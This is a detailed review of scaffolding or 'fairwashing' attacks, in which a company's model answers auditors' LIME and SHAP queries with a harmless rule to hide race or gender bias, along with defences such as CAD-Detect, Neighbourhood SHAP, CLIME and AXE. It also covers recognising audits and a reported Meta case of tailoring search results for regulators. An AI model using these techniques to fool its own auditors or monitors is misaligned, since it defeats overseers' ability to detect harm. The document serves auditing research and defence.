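Hiding race from an explanation helps a company only if the people who read the explanation then approve the model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested this with law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The students judged a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime.

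The researchers first showed 47 students the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants and asked which ones a model should and shouldn't use. The students clearly objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two preferred features. The model consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show some participants the real model and others only an explanation of it.

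The researchers wrote three explanations of the model, also as if-then rules, and each matched the model's answers for 97% to 99% of defendants in a test set. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
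|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation | included | included | 10% |
| Explanation | left out | left out | 70% |
| Explanation | left out | included | 88% |

Students who saw race and gender in the explanation were as wary as those who saw the model, so merely having an explanation made no difference. Leaving race and gender out of the explanation made most students willing to deploy a model that used both, despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. The reasons students gave fit this pattern. Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between either figure and 9.1%.

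An explanation can match nearly all of a model's outputs without mentioning race because other features carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that in the extreme case, where two features always agree, the model can use the prohibited one and the explanation can mention only the acceptable one, yet the model and the explanation will always give the same outputs. Their measure of fidelity counts matching outputs, so it can't detect the substitution. An auditor who accepted a 98% match as proof that an explanation is right could make the same mistake as the students.

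In a follow-up, six of the original students could explore the model interactively, for example by requesting its rules for defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the group was tiny, and the tool's answers were accurate.

The explanations in this study were lists of rules for the whole model, not LIME or SHAP attributions for one decision, so it doesn't measure trust after a scaffolding attack. It is still relevant because the attack can remove race from an explanation, and people who see an explanation without race tend to accept the model. But these students had nothing else to judge by, whereas a real auditor could also look at how the model treats different groups.

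Baniecki and Biecek describe another experiment, by Schneider and colleagues, in which 140 online workers judged whether a model had correctly classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers had manipulated some of the explanations, and found from the workers' 3,500 answers that the manipulation deceived many of them.

### What a company needs to know, and what it costs

A company needs little special knowledge to deceive an explainer. In Carmichael and Scheirer's scenario, the company sees only the queries and doesn't know which explainer the auditor uses or when the audit happens. But it already has plenty of real records, and anyone can find out how LIME and SHAP alter their inputs. The auditor's queries may also stand out because one explanation can take thousands of them. Carmichael and Scheirer advise auditors to limit how fast they send queries to avoid suspicion,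 and note that queries can be expensive.

Real audits may be even easier to recognise. According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, regulators typically declare their audits, or companies can easily detect them. A company that knows which queries come from the auditor can answer them with a different model, without having to detect artificial records. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that LIME and SHAP can't reveal such a switch because they use only the model's outputs.

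A scaffolding attack directly costs a company little. It requires a second rule and a detector, and the company loses no business because its decisions about real people hardly change. The company probably has more to lose from getting caught. Somebody has to write a program to mislead an auditor, and an employee or a court could expose it.

When the auditor measures approval rates instead of running an explainer, hiding a small disparity takes even less. Suppose the rules allow a gap of ε between the approval rates of two groups, and the true gap in the auditor's sample is d. Godinot and colleagues show that the company must change at least

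(d − ε) × n

answers, rounded up, where n is the number of people in the smaller group. In a balanced sample of 400 people, with a gap 0.01 above the limit, that is 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If the smaller group had only 40 people, two changed answers could hide an excess of 0.05.

This deception differs from the scaffolding attack, which changes the model's outputs for artificial queries but not its outputs for real people. An auditor who compared approval rates and also ran an explainer would force a dishonest company to use both deceptions.

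A company that treats strange queries differently isn't necessarily hiding discrimination. Carmichael and Scheirer mention two other motives, protecting people's privacy and preventing outsiders from copying a model by sending it many queries. A company with either motive could mislead an auditor's explainer without meaning to conceal how it treats anyone.

### Documented cases

No company appears to have been publicly caught rigging LIME or SHAP to deceive an auditor. The attacks in Baniecki and Biecek's survey are experiments on research datasets, and the survey calls for a catalogue of harms and near misses from explanations used in practice. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since a successfully deceived auditor would see an explanation that looked ordinary.

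In a 2025 lending case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest, a student lender that used algorithms to assess applications, had sent rejected applicants "inaccurate and non-specific" notices of the reasons, and that these notices prevented people from understanding their own creditworthiness. Earnest settled but denied the allegations and any violation of the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). The National Law Review reports that the alleged failure to give the real reasons came from limitations in the system's design, which suggests poor engineering more than a plan to mislead.

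Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies delayed access to data, supplied data with errors, or changed an algorithm while researchers were studying it. Some of these may have been accidents. Their main example is Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025) describes internal documents showing that Meta knew Japanese regulators were searching its ad library to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. One document describes the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". After a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in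 a week, and none in the last four days. Meta later added the tactic to a playbook for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

Meta denies this was misleading. Its spokesman said the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. In this respect the case differs from a scaffolding attack, which doesn't improve the treatment of real people at all, and it also involved no explainer. But if the documents are accurate, Meta worked out which searches its overseers were likely to make and cleaned up those results first, so the searches made its platforms look cleaner than they were.

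## Detecting a deceptive model and correcting the explanation

A model that follows one rule for real people and another for an explainer's queries will sometimes give opposite answers to two nearly identical records. Suppose a lender's model refuses every real woman but accepts an artificial record that closely resembles several of them. The record and the acceptance are each ordinary, but it is unusual for a record like that to be accepted. Conditional anomaly detection (CAD) finds outputs that are unusual for their inputs, and Carmichael and Scheirer used it in 2023 to build a defence against the scaffolding attack.

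The defence consists of three algorithms. KNN-CAD scores how well a model's output for one record fits its outputs for similar real records. CAD-Detect uses these scores to decide whether the model is deceiving an explainer, and CAD-Defend uses them to correct the explanation.

### What the auditor needs

The auditor still sees only the model's final decisions, such as "accept" or "refuse". If the model returns a number, such as a crime rate, the auditor first sorts the numbers into bins.

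The auditor also needs reference data, meaning real records the auditor collected independently and the company probably didn't use for training. The auditor sends these records to the model and saves its answers. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, such as which applicants would have repaid their loans, because the method only compares the model's answers with each other.

The method therefore tests a model's consistency, not its accuracy or fairness. A lender that refused every woman, whether the applicant was real or artificial, would pass. But that lender would not be hiding anything, so an ordinary explainer should reveal that gender matters to its decisions.

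### Scoring one answer

To score the model's answer to a record, KNN-CAD finds the record's "k nearest neighbours" (KNN), which are the k reference records closest to it. In the experiments, Carmichael and Scheirer put all the columns on a common scale and measured the distance between two records by adding up their differences in every column.

KNN-CAD then splits the neighbours into those that got the same answer as the record and those that got the other answer. It summarises the distances in each group with one number, such as their mean, median or maximum, and calculates:

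score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

Suppose the model accepts a record whose accepted neighbours are at a distance of 0.2 and whose refused neighbours are at 0.6. The score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so the acceptance fits fairly well. If the model had refused the same record, the distances would swap and the score would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which is more suspicious. The score is 1 if every neighbour got the same answer as the record, because d_other then counts as infinite, and 0 if none did.

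Carmichael and Scheirer derive this formula by treating the logarithm of d_other / d_same as log-odds and converting it to a probability. The score is still only a ratio of distances, so 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance that the answer is normal.

Carmichael and Scheirer's main experiments used 15 neighbours and the maximum distance in each group, which can make an answer look suspicious even when nearly all the neighbours agree with it. Suppose 14 of the 15 neighbours got the same answer as the record, at distances from 0.1 to 0.6, and the remaining one, at 0.2, got the other answer. The score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, low enough to look suspicious. With the minimum distance in each group, the score would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.67. In a separate analysis of one dataset, they found that the minimum generally worked best, although the options gave similar results.

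### Comparing real and artificial records

CAD-Detect tests whether low scores are more common among the explainer's artificial records than among real ones. A single low score is weak evidence of deception, because any model has borderline cases where similar people get different answers.

It gives 90% of the reference data to KNN-CAD as possible neighbours and holds back the other 10%. The explainer makes altered copies of the held-back records, the model answers both the originals and the copies, and KNN-CAD scores all the answers. For each set, CAD-Detect draws a cumulative curve, which shows the share of scores at or below each value. A set with many low scores has a curve that rises early, with a larger area under it. The detection score is the difference between the areas:

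Δ = area for the altered copies − area for the real records

CAD-Detect reports deception if Δ is at or above a threshold that the auditor has chosen.

For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the cumulative curve equals one minus the average score, so comparing the areas is the same as comparing the averages. If the scores average 0.9 for answers to real records and 0.6 for answers to the copies, the areas are 0.1 and 0.4, and Δ is 0.3.

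In the lender example, the harmless rule might accept a copy of a woman's record with low repayments. If the copy's nearest real neighbours are mostly women, whom the lender refused, the acceptance gets a low score. The harmless rule refuses a copy with high repayments, and this looks normal because it matches the neighbours' outcomes. CAD-Detect can therefore detect the deception only where the harmless and biased rules give different answers.

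A non-deceptive model, which uses the same rule for every input, can also have a positive Δ. An explainer's copies may be far from any real record, and their nearest neighbours may be a mixture of accepted and refused people. The model's answers for the copies then fit the neighbours poorly. Gender is also only one of many columns in the distance calculation, so the neighbours of an artificial woman may include many men.

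### How well the attack worked

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the defence on COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, which combines census and police data on US communities from the 1990s. They copied the attacks from Slack and colleagues' original experiments. The biased rules used race or gender. The harmless rule used loan repayments on German Credit and one or two decoy columns of random values on the other two datasets.

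This gave five attacks, each with a LIME version and a SHAP version. For comparison, the researchers also ran the three biased rules without disguise. The company's detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

They measured the attack's success in two ways. The first is the share of real records on which the disguised model gives the same answer as the biased rule, since a company that wants to discriminate needs its real decisions to stay the same. The second is the accuracy of the company's detector, giving equal weight to real and artificial records.

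| Attack | Real decisions unchanged, LIME | Real decisions unchanged, SHAP | Detector accuracy, LIME | Detector accuracy, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one decoy | 99% | 93% | 99% | 82% |
| COMPAS, two decoys | 99% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| German Credit | 100% | 83% | 99% | 71% |
| Communities and Crime, one decoy | 100% | 97% | 99% | 85% |
| Communities and Crime, two decoys | 100% | 99% | 99% | 85% |

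Deceiving LIME had almost no downside for the company, but deceiving SHAP was harder. On the German Credit dataset, the disguise changed the decision for about one real applicant in six, because the detector misclassified some real applicants as artificial queries. A lender might not accept that many unintended decisions just to mislead an auditor.

### Detection scores

The table shows Δ for the undisguised models and for the attacks. For datasets with two attacks, the one with a single decoy comes first.

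| Dataset | LIME, undisguised | LIME, attack | SHAP, undisguised | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

Within each dataset, every attack scored higher than the undisguised model. With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught all five attacks without a false alarm. With LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did so.

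With LIME, the highest score for an undisguised model, 0.11 on COMPAS, is just below the lowest score for an attack, 0.12 on Communities and Crime. The gap is narrow because LIME's less realistic copies raise the scores of undisguised models.

These figures are averages over ten trials, and the scores of 0.11 and 0.12 each have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, the undisguised COMPAS model would score higher than a given attack on Communities and Crime in about one pair of trials out of four. A threshold of 0.115 would falsely flag the COMPAS model about 31% of the time and miss each attack on Communities and Crime about as often. These percentages are rough because the averages are rounded to two decimal places, but a single trial with LIME clearly can't separate the two cases reliably.

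Thresholds at either end of SHAP's window are also unreliable. The undisguised model on Communities and Crime averaged 0.00, so a threshold of 0.00 would produce a false alarm in many trials. A threshold of 0.12 would often miss the attacks that averaged 0.12. A threshold near the middle, such as 0.06, is several standard deviations from any of the averages.

### Choosing the threshold beforehand

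Carmichael and Scheirer found these windows after running the experiments, when they knew which models were deceptive. A real auditor has one company's model and doesn't know whether it is deceptive. An auditor who uses LIME and sets the threshold at 0.10 could wrongly accuse a company of deceit if its model is like the undisguised COMPAS one. With a threshold of 0.13, the auditor would usually miss both attacks on Communities and Crime.

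Tuning thresholds on labelled examples is a common problem in anomaly detection. *K^4* (2025), a paper on finding anomalies in computer logs, notes that many earlier methods did this and calls it "an unrealistic luxury in real deployments".

Repeating the test and averaging the results would reduce random variation, but the auditor still wouldn't know what score to expect from an undisguised model on a new dataset. With LIME, the undisguised models' scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 across just three datasets, so an undisguised model on a fourth could easily score above 0.12.

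Three undisguised models also give very little evidence about how often the test would produce a false alarm. Even if 63% of undisguised models scored above a given threshold, three chosen at random would all score below it about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). So after three models without a false alarm, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 63%.

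The general formula for the number of honest cases needed, m, is

m = log(δ) / log(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and 1 − δ is the required confidence. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) uses it to plan tests of factory inspection systems. At 95% confidence, it takes at least 29 normal cases to support a false-alarm rate of 10%, and at least 299 to support a rate of 1%. The cases have to be independent and representative of the ones the test will face. For CAD-Detect, each case would be a whole honest model, so ten trials with the same three models don't count as 30 cases.

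An auditor who knows what honest models look like on the data could use a less demanding approach and set a threshold. With LIME on COMPAS, for example, any threshold between about 0.15 and 0.25 would clearly separate the undisguised model from the attacks. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues more generally that an auditor can detect manipulation only with some prior idea of which models to expect for the task.

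An auditor could estimate what values of Δ to expect without deception by training several models to imitate the company's answers to real records. In a scaffolding attack, those answers follow the biased rule, and the imitations would have no second rule for artificial queries. Carmichael and Scheirer didn't try this, and it would work only if the imitations were similar enough to the company's model.

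Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, applied a similar idea to a different deception, in which the company supplies altered Grad-CAM explanations of a text classifier. They trained 35 reference models on the company's reported decisions and checked whether its explanations were outliers compared with those of the reference models. Detection became harder when the reference models varied more in design, because ordinary differences between models could then hide the deception's effect. An auditor who knew little about the company's model would probably face the same problem with CAD-Detect.

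The auditor chooses the explainer, so the simplest improvement is to use SHAP. SHAP's window is much wider, and the three undisguised models all scored at or below zero, as Carmichael and Scheirer's theory predicts for an honest model. This is evidence from only three models, but it gives an auditor a reason to set the threshold a little above zero before seeing any results.

### Correcting the explanation

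Detecting deception doesn't tell the auditor what the model is hiding. CAD-Defend tries to recover the true explanation by changing which artificial records the explainer uses. In Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm, the steps are:

1. The explainer makes its usual altered copies of the record.
2. The model answers them, and KNN-CAD scores the answers.
3. CAD-Defend discards every copy whose score is at or below a cut-off.
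4. The explainer makes new copies to replace the discarded ones, and the process repeats until there are enough.
5. The explainer computes attributions from the remaining copies.

The cut-off is separate from the threshold for Δ. The algorithm can set it from the reference records' scores, for example so that 10% of those scores fall below it. The published settings list a fixed value of 0.75, which keeps a copy only if the neighbours with the other answer are more than three times as far away as those with the same answer.

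The lender example shows how this can work, assuming each copy's nearest neighbours share its gender. The harmless rule accepts an artificial woman with low repayments, but the lender refused the real women near her, so CAD-Defend discards the copy. It also discards an artificial man with high repayments, whom the harmless rule refuses. The remaining copies are mostly women with high repayments, all refused, and men with low repayments, all accepted.

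Among these copies, gender and repayments predict the answer equally well, so the copies can't show which one the lender uses. But the lender's detector also mistakes a few copies for real people, and the lender's model answers those by gender. Those answers match the neighbours' answers, so the copies survive, and some describe women with low repayments whom the model refused. Gender then predicts every remaining answer and repayments don't, so a linear model attributes the answers to gender. If there are very few such copies, the correction could be incomplete.

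### How faithful the corrected explanations were

The researchers measured an explanation's fidelity by how highly it ranked the feature that the biased rule uses. They computed the rank correlation between the explainer's ranking of all the features and the true ranking, in which that feature comes first and the rest are tied. The low numbers in the table don't necessarily mean that the explanations were bad. With 20 features, even an explanation that ranks the relevant one first has a correlation of only about 0.38, because the measure also compares the order of the 19 equally irrelevant features.

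| Attack | LIME: undisguised | LIME: attack | LIME: corrected | SHAP: undisguised | SHAP: attack | SHAP: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one decoy | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS, two decoys | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, one decoy | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
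| Communities and Crime, two decoys | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

In every case, the attack lowered fidelity and CAD-Defend raised it again. On COMPAS and German Credit, the corrected explanations were about as faithful as those of the undisguised models. Race also regained its importance among the three highest-ranked features in the COMPAS explanations.

The results on Communities and Crime are harder to interpret. With two decoys, the corrected explanations scored much higher than those for the undisguised model, although a correction should at best restore the original explanation. SHAP's score for the undisguised model was only 0.08, so the attack could not lower it much. CAD-Defend may have improved SHAP by removing unhelpful copies, but it also lowered LIME's score on the undisguised model from 0.21 to 0.16. Something about this dataset or the measure makes the scores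 unstable.

The correction was also incomplete with LIME and one decoy on this dataset. The racial feature rose only to second place in the explanations, where an auditor would still have seen it. Baniecki and Biecek say in their survey that the defence "partially uncovers" the attack, which seems a fair summary of this case.

Carmichael and Scheirer also compared the corrected attributions with the explainer's attributions for the undisguised model. The average squared difference was between 0.00 and 0.05 in all the experiments, and they concluded that the two agreed closely. This average is weaker evidence than the rankings that the correction worked, because it covers all the features, and most of them have attributions near zero in both explanations. If an explanation of a model with 100 features wrongly moved 0.4 of the credit from race to a decoy, the average squared difference would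 be (0.16 + 0.16) / 100 = 0.0032, which rounds to 0.00.

### How many queries the defence takes

Running the company's model usually takes up most of the defence's time, so the number of queries matters. On COMPAS, CAD-Detect's detection score varied little between trials once it used about 1,000 artificial records. That is fewer than the 5,000 that LIME used to explain a single decision under the researchers' settings. The auditor also has to send the real reference records to the model.

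CAD-Defend needs more queries because each copy it discards has already used one. An explanation that needs 5,000 copies takes about 10,000 queries on average if half the copies are discarded, and about 50,000 if 90% are. If no copy passes, the process never finishes unless the auditor limits the number of rounds or lowers the cut-off.

KNN-CAD also seemed to need little reference data. On COMPAS, its fidelity hardly fell when the researchers used only 10% of the data. Fidelity here measures how closely KNN-CAD's scores match the company's detector. Answers to records that the detector treats as real should score 1, and answers to records that it treats as artificial should score 0. Fidelity equals one minus the average squared error, with equal weight on real and artificial records.

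By this measure, a useless method that gave every answer a score of 0.5 would have a fidelity of 0.75. During the attacks, KNN-CAD's fidelity was 0.70 to 0.81 with LIME and 0.61 to 0.79 with SHAP, so it did little better than that and sometimes worse. But the measure is also unfair to KNN-CAD. When the biased and harmless rules agree on an artificial record, the answer looks normal and should get a high score, but the measure counts that score as an error. If the rules agree on half of the artificial records, even a perfect check for consistency would have a fidelity of about 0.75. The measure therefore can't show that KNN-CAD judges individual records well, or that a small reference dataset is enough for it to do so. CAD-Detect still works because it needs only a difference between averages over many records.

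### Data the auditor can trust

The reference data have to represent the people the model makes decisions about, and Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that such data can be expensive or difficult to collect. If the auditor has few records of older women, for example, the nearest neighbours of an artificial record of an older woman will be records of people who differ from her in important ways, and its score will be unreliable. The experiments avoided this problem by taking the auditor's records from the same dataset as the company's.

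The company must also answer the queries on the reference records with the model it actually uses. If it recognised the audit and answered every query with the harmless rule, CAD-Detect would detect no inconsistency.

A company could recognise an audit from a long run of queries that are all variations on one record. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing the variations on many records so that similar queries don't arrive one after another. They don't report testing how well this conceals the audit.

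### Harder cases than the experiments

All the models in these experiments followed very simple rules. Each biased rule used only one feature, and when the decoy is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the harmless rule disagrees with the biased one about half of the time. This makes the deception easier to detect, because about half of the harmless rule's answers conflict with the model's answers for similar real people.

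A company with a subtler bias could use a harmless rule that usually gives the same answer as the biased one. Suppose answers to real records have an average score of 0.9, and answers to artificial records average 0.9 where the two rules agree and 0.1 where they disagree. If the rules disagree on half of the artificial records, the average across all artificial records is 0.5 and Δ is 0.40. If they disagree on 10%, the average is 0.82 and Δ is 0.08, which is lower than LIME's score for the undisguised COMPAS model. The lender with a moderate gap in approval rates, who has the most to gain from a scaffolding attack, would therefore also be harder to catch.

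Honest models in real use are more complicated too. A credit model that combines dozens of features may give different answers to applicants that KNN-CAD treats as similar, because the distance calculation doesn't account for which differences matter. These inconsistencies don't raise Δ if they are equally common among real and artificial records, but the experiments can't show whether they are.

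Carmichael and Scheirer also did not test a company that uses the harmless rule only some of the time. If the company used it for a random half of the queries it recognised as artificial, Δ would rise only half as far above its value for the undisguised model. With SHAP on German Credit, Δ would be about 0.035 instead of 0.12, putting it below a threshold of 0.06. But the company would also hide less, because SHAP would still give gender roughly half the attribution it has in the undisguised model. A company could avoid this trade-off by hiding its real rule completely in a few sensitive cases and behaving consistently in the rest.

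In experiments with altered explanations, Schneider and colleagues found that small deceptions were much harder to detect than large ones. Classifiers trained on labelled examples of deception rarely exceeded 60% accuracy on the smallest changes, where guessing would give 50%, but exceeded 90% on larger ones. These figures don't apply to CAD-Detect, which examines different evidence, but an auditor shouldn't expect a method that detects extreme attacks to detect mild ones equally well.

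Researchers still rely on the same narrow set of tests. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) introduces another explainer and tests its resistance to deception on the same three datasets with the same five attacks. Passing these tests shows that a method can counter one family of attacks, but a company that knows about the defence could choose an attack from another family. Baniecki and Biecek noted in 2023 that nobody had yet studied how to get around defences for explanations. Kumar and Kasyap's *Crushing the Evidence* (2026) now reports a form of deception that CAD-Detect does not catch.

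## Other defences and what an audit by explanation can establish

CAD-Detect and CAD-Defend let an explainer make its usual unrealistic records and then check the model's answers to them. Other researchers have tried to change the explainer so that its records look real, which would defeat a scaffolding attack. Sarpong and Commey recommend this remedy for both deliberate deception and the accidental errors that off-distribution queries cause. Making every query realistic is hard, though, and the attempts so far either change what the explanation means or require extra knowledge about the data.

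### Comparing people with their neighbours

SHAP fills in absent features with values from reference records, which usually come from the whole population, so a 20-year-old student's record may receive a retired surgeon's income. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference records that resemble the input. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the record's distance from the input on the absent features and σ, the bandwidth, sets the size of the neighbourhood. The method is the same as ordinary SHAP when the bandwidth is very large, and all the attributions approach zero as the bandwidth does.

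To test the method, they trained two detectors to tell real records from its queries. Both did significantly worse when the neighbourhoods were small. They also repeated the scaffolding attack on COMPAS and averaged the results over ten randomly chosen defendants. The decoy column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race got a larger share of the attribution than with Kernel SHAP.

However, the published algorithm sends the model the same queries as ordinary SHAP, including the unrealistic ones, and gives less weight to the answers for distant records. An auditor can therefore try several bandwidths without sending new queries, but a company could still recognise the audit.

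Neighbourhood SHAP also measures something different from SHAP. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction of bicycle rentals on a very hot day. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution because warm days generally have more rentals. Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative attribution because, among hot days, the hotter ones have slightly fewer rentals. In an audit, this local comparison could make discrimination look small. If a lender refuses every woman and no men, and 90% of the weight in a woman's neighbourhood falls on other women, the attributions for her refusal add up to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest rescaling the attributions before comparing them with SHAP's.

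Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear whether the method keeps SHAP's mathematical properties, while its developers maintain that all the Shapley axioms still hold. A small calculation suggests that both are partly right. It uses the hospital records in which x₁ (in hospital) and x₂ (has a bed number) always agree, with half the patients at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The model is f = x₁, the input is (1, 1), and a reference record's weight halves for each absent feature on which it differs from the input.

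| Features present | Average output, SHAP | Average output, Neighbourhood SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| x₁ only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x₂ only | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SHAP attributes 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, as it should for a model that ignores x₂. Neighbourhood SHAP attributes 0.27 and −0.07. These are correct Shapley values for the averages in the right-hand column, so the axioms hold in that sense. But a feature the model ignores no longer gets zero, because distance along that feature affects which patients count as neighbours. An auditor who saw a small attribution for race would have to work out whether it came from the model or from the weighting.

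### Writing down what is possible

CLIME, a variant of LIME, creates only records that satisfy rules supplied by the user. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, give examples for a bank's marketing data. If the bank has never contacted a client, the time since the last contact must be undefined and the outcome of that contact unknown. Another rule requires students to be unmarried and under 35. Software for solving logical formulas then picks records at random from all those that obey the rules.

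Carmichael and Scheirer object that someone with expert knowledge has to write these constraints by hand, and that the data must be discrete. Handwritten constraints can also exclude real cases, as the rule about students would exclude a real 40-year-old student. However, the objection applies less to the experiment in which CLIME resisted the scaffolding attack. The only constraint there limited how many features of an artificial record could differ from each of three real records near the input. Writing that rule takes no expert knowledge, although the researchers did have to divide continuous columns into categories.

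Shrotri and colleagues explained 200 decisions by a disguised model that predicts reoffending from race. LIME ranked the decoy feature first in all 200. With a limit of two differing features, CLIME ranked race first in 60% of cases. With a limit of five or more, the decoy was almost always first, because the company's detector could again recognise the records. For an undisguised model, the top feature changed very little with the limit. They therefore suggest that a change in the top feature could be a warning of deception. That would need testing on more complicated honest models, since the bicycle example shows that a feature's importance can change with neighbourhood size even in an honest model.

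CLIME also estimates, with a statistical guarantee, how often its linear surrogate and the model agree on the permitted records. For a model of people's incomes, agreement rose from 68% to 98% when the researchers restricted the records to a narrower group. The estimate helps users find a region where a linear explanation is adequate. As the researchers point out, a high estimate can't rule out a scaffolding attack, because the surrogate may describe the harmless rule perfectly.

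### Following the shape of the data

EMaP (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2022) tries to learn where realistic records lie instead of relying on hand-written rules. Carmichael and Scheirer report that it better preserves the overall shape of the data by altering records along orthogonal directions of the region that real data occupy, and that this helps against the scaffolding attack. The explanation then depends on how well the reference data represent that shape, which they may do poorly for small groups of people.

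For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) replaces LIME's grey patches with photorealistic ones generated by another network. In one picture of a band-aid, this method was the only one of three LIME variants to rank the band-aid as most important, but the second network also influences the explanation.

Explanations based on gradients have a similar weakness, even though they don't use artificial queries. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that two models can agree on all real data yet have different gradients, because a gradient also describes how the output would change in directions that real data never take. The paper proposes keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the real data. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the real data, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The correction changes both to (0.5,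 0.5).

The corrected explanation can no longer hide a difference that has no effect on real people. But if x₁ is race and x₂ is a feature that always matches it, the explanation can't show which one the model uses. Every method that relies only on realistic data has this limit, and an auditor investigating discrimination may need to know whether the model uses race.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

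Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, combined two existing explainers instead of improving the queries. SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME attribution by its SHAP attribution. They got the idea from repeating the original attack on COMPAS with company detectors of varying quality, measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. LIME resisted the attack until the detector's score passed about 0.7 and then failed quickly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 but got worse more gradually.

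SHLIME's explanations stayed more than 80% accurate until the detector's score reached about 0.75, then gradually became less accurate. The test used detectors built to deceive LIME or SHAP, and the authors acknowledge that they never trained one to deceive SHLIME. A real company that knew about SHLIME could train a detector to deceive it. The company could probably make that detector good enough, since Carmichael and Scheirer's worked well on the same data.

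Multiplying LIME and SHAP attributions is also a strange defence. If a company gets race's LIME attribution down to zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP value is, so deceiving one explainer is enough to remove race from the combined explanation. The paper treats SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, and two negative attributions would multiply to a positive one. An auditor would learn more by comparing the two explanations, because a large disagreement would be a reason to investigate.

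### Scoring an explanation against real records

Another approach checks the finished explanation without changing the explainer. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AXE. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons.) AXE uses only the few features that an explanation ranks highest. For each real record, it finds the records most similar on those features and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for that record. The explanation's score is the share of outputs that AXE predicts correctly.

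Suppose a lender that refuses all women has eight applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Women with high repayments | 3 | refuse |
| Women with low repayments | 1 | refuse |
| Men with high repayments | 1 | accept |
| Men with low repayments | 3 | accept |

An explanation that names gender scores 1.00, because people of the same gender always get the same output. An explanation that names repayments scores 0.75. Most people with high repayments are refused and most with low repayments are accepted, so a prediction based on repayments is wrong for only one man and one woman. A scaffolding attack can't change these scores, because AXE doesn't create artificial records.

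Rawal and colleagues tested this on ten disguised models, using the same three datasets as the original attack. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and some naming a decoy. A metric passed if it scored the true explanation above the false ones.

| Metric | What it measures | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | how well the top features predict the model's outputs | 10 of 10 |
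| PGI | how much the output changes when the top features change | 7 of 10 |
| PGU | how little the output changes when the bottom features change | 3 of 10 |

AXE scored the true explanations between 0.96 and 1.00 and the decoys between 0.68 and 0.77. PGI and PGU did worse because both alter records, and the disguised models apply the harmless rule to altered records.

The paper's claim that AXE "can determine when protected attributes are used to make predictions" is too strong, because a feature can predict a model's outputs even if the model doesn't use it. If every woman in the example had high repayments and every man had low ones, gender and repayments would both score 1.00, whichever one the lender used.

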